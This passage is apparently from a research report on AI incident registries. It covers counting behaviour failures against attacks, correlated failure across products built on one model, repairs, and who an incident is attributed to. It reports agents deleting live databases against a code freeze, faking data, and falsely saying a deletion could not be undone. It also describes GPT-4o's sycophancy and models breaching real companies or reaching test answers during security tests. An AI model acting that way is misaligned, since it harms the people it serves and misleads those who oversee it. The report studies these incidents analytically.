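Failures with no adversary make up 19% of the records but 47% of those with real harm. Of the 92 failures with no adversary, 44 involve robots or other physical machines that don't use generative AI. In another 38, a generative AI agent took the action itself, and 34 of these caused harm. Attacks in which a generative AI agent acted caused harm in 44 cases, so among published cases involving these agents, attackers and the agents' own behaviour account for fairly similar numbers of harmful events.

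The true share of behaviour failures that do harm may be lower than 87 out of 92, because hardly anyone publishes an account of an agent that nearly deleted something. Security researchers do publish flaws that nobody has exploited, which is why the registry has 285 reported flaws and demonstrations with almost no harm.

Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or rank vendors. It has no data on how many agents are in use, and its counts depend on who publishes. One research website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, and companies with established disclosure programmes are more visible. The researchers also work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest. The registry is good evidence that behaviour failures are not a minor problem compared with hacking,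 but it can't show whether large developers have more of them.

Tests designed around attackers can miss these failures too. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of tests for AI agents, rely on an attacker's instruction hidden in something the agent reads. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

### One model in many products

Products built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time, whereas employees' mistakes are mostly unrelated to each other. This difference affects how much a developer's chance of a repeat incident grows as it adds products.

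Suppose a developer has ten products, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance of two or more failures is 1 minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

1 − 0.9^10 − (10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9) = 26%

If all ten share one model and always fail together, there is a 10% chance that all ten fail and a 90% chance that none does. The average is one failure a year in both cases. The public record also depends on whether a database counts ten simultaneous failures as ten incidents or one.

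| | Two or more incidents in one year | Two or more incidents in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Products fail independently | 26% | 99.97% |
| Shared model, counted as ten incidents | 10% | 65% |
| Shared model, counted as one incident | 0% | 26% |

With the same average number of failures, a repeat within ten years can therefore be almost certain or fairly unlikely. The developer with the shared model has fewer bad years, but each is much worse. The last row, which AIID's variant rule could produce, doesn't show how much worse.

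Suppose the developer doubles its range to twenty products. If they fail independently, the chance of two or more failures in a year rises from 26% to 61%. If they all share the same model, it stays at 10%. Adding products raises the chance of a repeat only if the new products can fail separately, so the number of different models may matter more than the number of products. Alphabet's search, advertising and driving systems are probably closer to the independent case, while a company with a few products on closely related models is closer to the shared one.

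Most real product ranges will fall in between. If about half of each product's 10% risk comes from the shared model and the rest from its own design, the chance of two or more failures among ten products is about 14%.

"Algorithmic monoculture" is the use of one algorithm to make many decisions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which several institutions use the same model and its errors become perfectly correlated. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would. Bommasani and colleagues then introduced a way to measure how often systems with shared components reject the same people. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) similarly describes how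 a flaw in one base model can spread through AI supply chains to many companies' products.

Perfect correlation is more plausible for a hiring score than for a chatbot. A language model's answers vary with the prompt and often between runs, and two companies may give the same model different instructions and permissions.

Language models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The number of providers may therefore overstate how independent their models are. If ten small developers' models have many weaknesses in common, the same failure at several of them may result more from shared training data or methods than from how each company works.

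But researchers have to decide what chance would predict. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer depends on the baseline they assume and on which models and questions they compare. Two models may share an error because the question is hard, just as two students who both miss the hardest question in an exam haven't necessarily copied from each other.

It is also unclear whether monoculture is worse than the alternative. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. Research on monoculture mostly concerns test answers, forecasts and decisions such as hiring and lending. It makes shared failures plausible, but we still don't know how often products built on one model have incidents together.

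### What a repair changes

In April 2025, a behaviour failure in one model reached a very large number of people. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, the model began to flatter users, a fault known as sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

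OpenAI trains the model by scoring its answers on several measures and adjusting it to favour answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. This fits the complexity explanation, although nobody had attacked the model.

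OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the launch. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. A larger trial of the same kind might only have made the company more confident, since people often enjoy flattery.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A company can't undo most data breaches in this way, because closing a security hole doesn't bring back data that somebody has already copied. Because ChatGPT's users shared one model, the fault reached them within two days, but OpenAI could also remove it quickly.

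The rollback removed the faulty version, but the tendency to flatter was older and more widespread. Fortune (2025) reported on 1 May that experts regarded sycophancy as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. This makes recurrence hard to define. If a later version of ChatGPT flatters its users, the failure has recurred in the broad sense, even though the April update is no longer in use.

Replit, which makes a coding agent, repaired a different part of its system after an incident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying the agent when it deleted a live database, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also produced fake data and a false statement that the deletion couldn't be reversed.

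Replit responded by automatically separating customers' live databases from their development databases, which customers previously had to do themselves. A spokesperson said the agent could no longer modify live data under any circumstance, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. This fix limits what the agent can access, so it should still work if Replit changes the model.

But it protects only Replit's customers. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, another company's coding tool. The industry had now had a similar failure twice, but different companies were involved each time,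 so none of them had a recurrence on its own record.

### Whose incident it is

Breach studies count a breach against the organisation that held the data, even if the hacker got in through a flaw in another company's software. Their findings on size therefore apply to the organisations that suffer breaches. The question about AI developers mostly concerns the organisations that supply the technology, which breach studies don't count. To get a similar result for AI, a researcher would have to count each incident against the business that used the system.

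In the PocketOS case, Anthropic made the model, Cursor supplied the tool and PocketOS lost its data. The rules that Allmendinger and colleagues used for their company totals give priority to deployers, so the incident would probably count against PocketOS, which used the agent in its own business. A count by model developer would attribute it to Anthropic.

The Replit case is less clear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists Replit as both developer and deployer. Neither that entry nor the summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) names a separate maker of the language model behind the agent. If another company supplied the model, the incident doesn't add to that company's total.

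The entry lists Lemkin and SaaStr only as harmed parties. But when an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in the home folder of Matt Shumer's Mac, the AI Incident Database listed Shumer as both deployer and harmed party. Both men had asked a coding agent to do some work and lost data. A researcher who counted incidents by deployer would attribute Lemkin's to a company but Shumer's to Shumer himself.

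An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose coding agents delete data at 60 small businesses, once at each. The agents come from six product makers, and each maker's agents cause ten of the incidents. Four of the makers use one developer's model, and the other two use another developer's.

| Incidents counted against | Organisations | With repeats | Largest organisation's share |
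|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used the agents | 60 | 0 | 2% |
| Product makers | 6 | 6 | 17% |
| Model developers | 2 | 2 | 67% |

The events are the same in every row, but the first row has no repeats and the last has two-thirds of the incidents at one developer. The choice of row matters especially when small product makers buy their models from a few large developers.

The published data suggest a much smaller effect, at least for companies that file with the SEC. Adding the 53 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues traced to component suppliers would leave the five leading companies' share at about 75–76%. But this calculation excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, whose totals would probably rise most.

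One way to decide whether an incident should be attributed to the model's developer or the product maker is to look at what would fix it. Only a change to the model or its instructions could have stopped GPT-4o's flattery, so that failure belongs to the model's developer. Replit could prevent further deletions by restricting the model's access, whichever model it used, so its incident belongs at least partly to the product maker. Many incidents will need to be attributed to both.

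De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, put more of the responsibility on developers. They looked for workplace incidents in which a system had a trait that workers didn't want for the task, such as being imaginative when they wanted it to be practical, and attributed 74% of these mismatches to developers. They based this on a survey of what 197 developers would prefer, and those developers hadn't necessarily built the systems involved. The result therefore describes the preferences of developers in general, and it can't separate the responsibility of a model's maker from that of the maker of a product built on it.

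### When a model breaks into another organisation

Some incidents are both an intrusion for the victim and a behaviour failure for the developer. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for two that happened during security tests in 2026. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 compromised a real company's live systems. In the other, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that compromised a security company. The victims suffered intrusions, as in an ordinary hack, but the problem for Anthropic was that its models had gone beyond the test.

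The attractive-target explanation can apply here too, but to the victim's size rather than the developer's. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models reached test solutions stored on Hugging Face's systems, according to the AI Incident Database. An organisation that holds something useful for a model's task may be a more likely target, and large hosts of code and data hold a lot of material. By contrast, a matching web address led Opus 4.7 to its victim, regardless of the victim's size.

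The trigger is also harder to classify than in either pure case. The testers had told the models to attack something, though not a real company. Nobody involved had hostile intentions, so these events seem to fit the registry's category of safety failures, but the victim's security staff would have good reason to call them attacks.

The victim and the developer also need to make different changes. Even after the victim fixes the weakness that let the model in, the same model may find a way into another company, so the developer needs to contain it better. Better containment still leaves the weakness open to human hackers until the victim fixes it.

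A researcher who combined breach records with AI incident records could count one event twice, once for the victim and once for the developer. This does no harm if the victim and developer are different organisations and the researcher keeps the totals separate. But the AI Incident Database lists an OpenAI research agent that reportedly compromised an internal chip-design server during an evaluation. If the server was OpenAI's own, adding the intrusions OpenAI suffered to its behaviour failures would make this one event look like a repeat incident.
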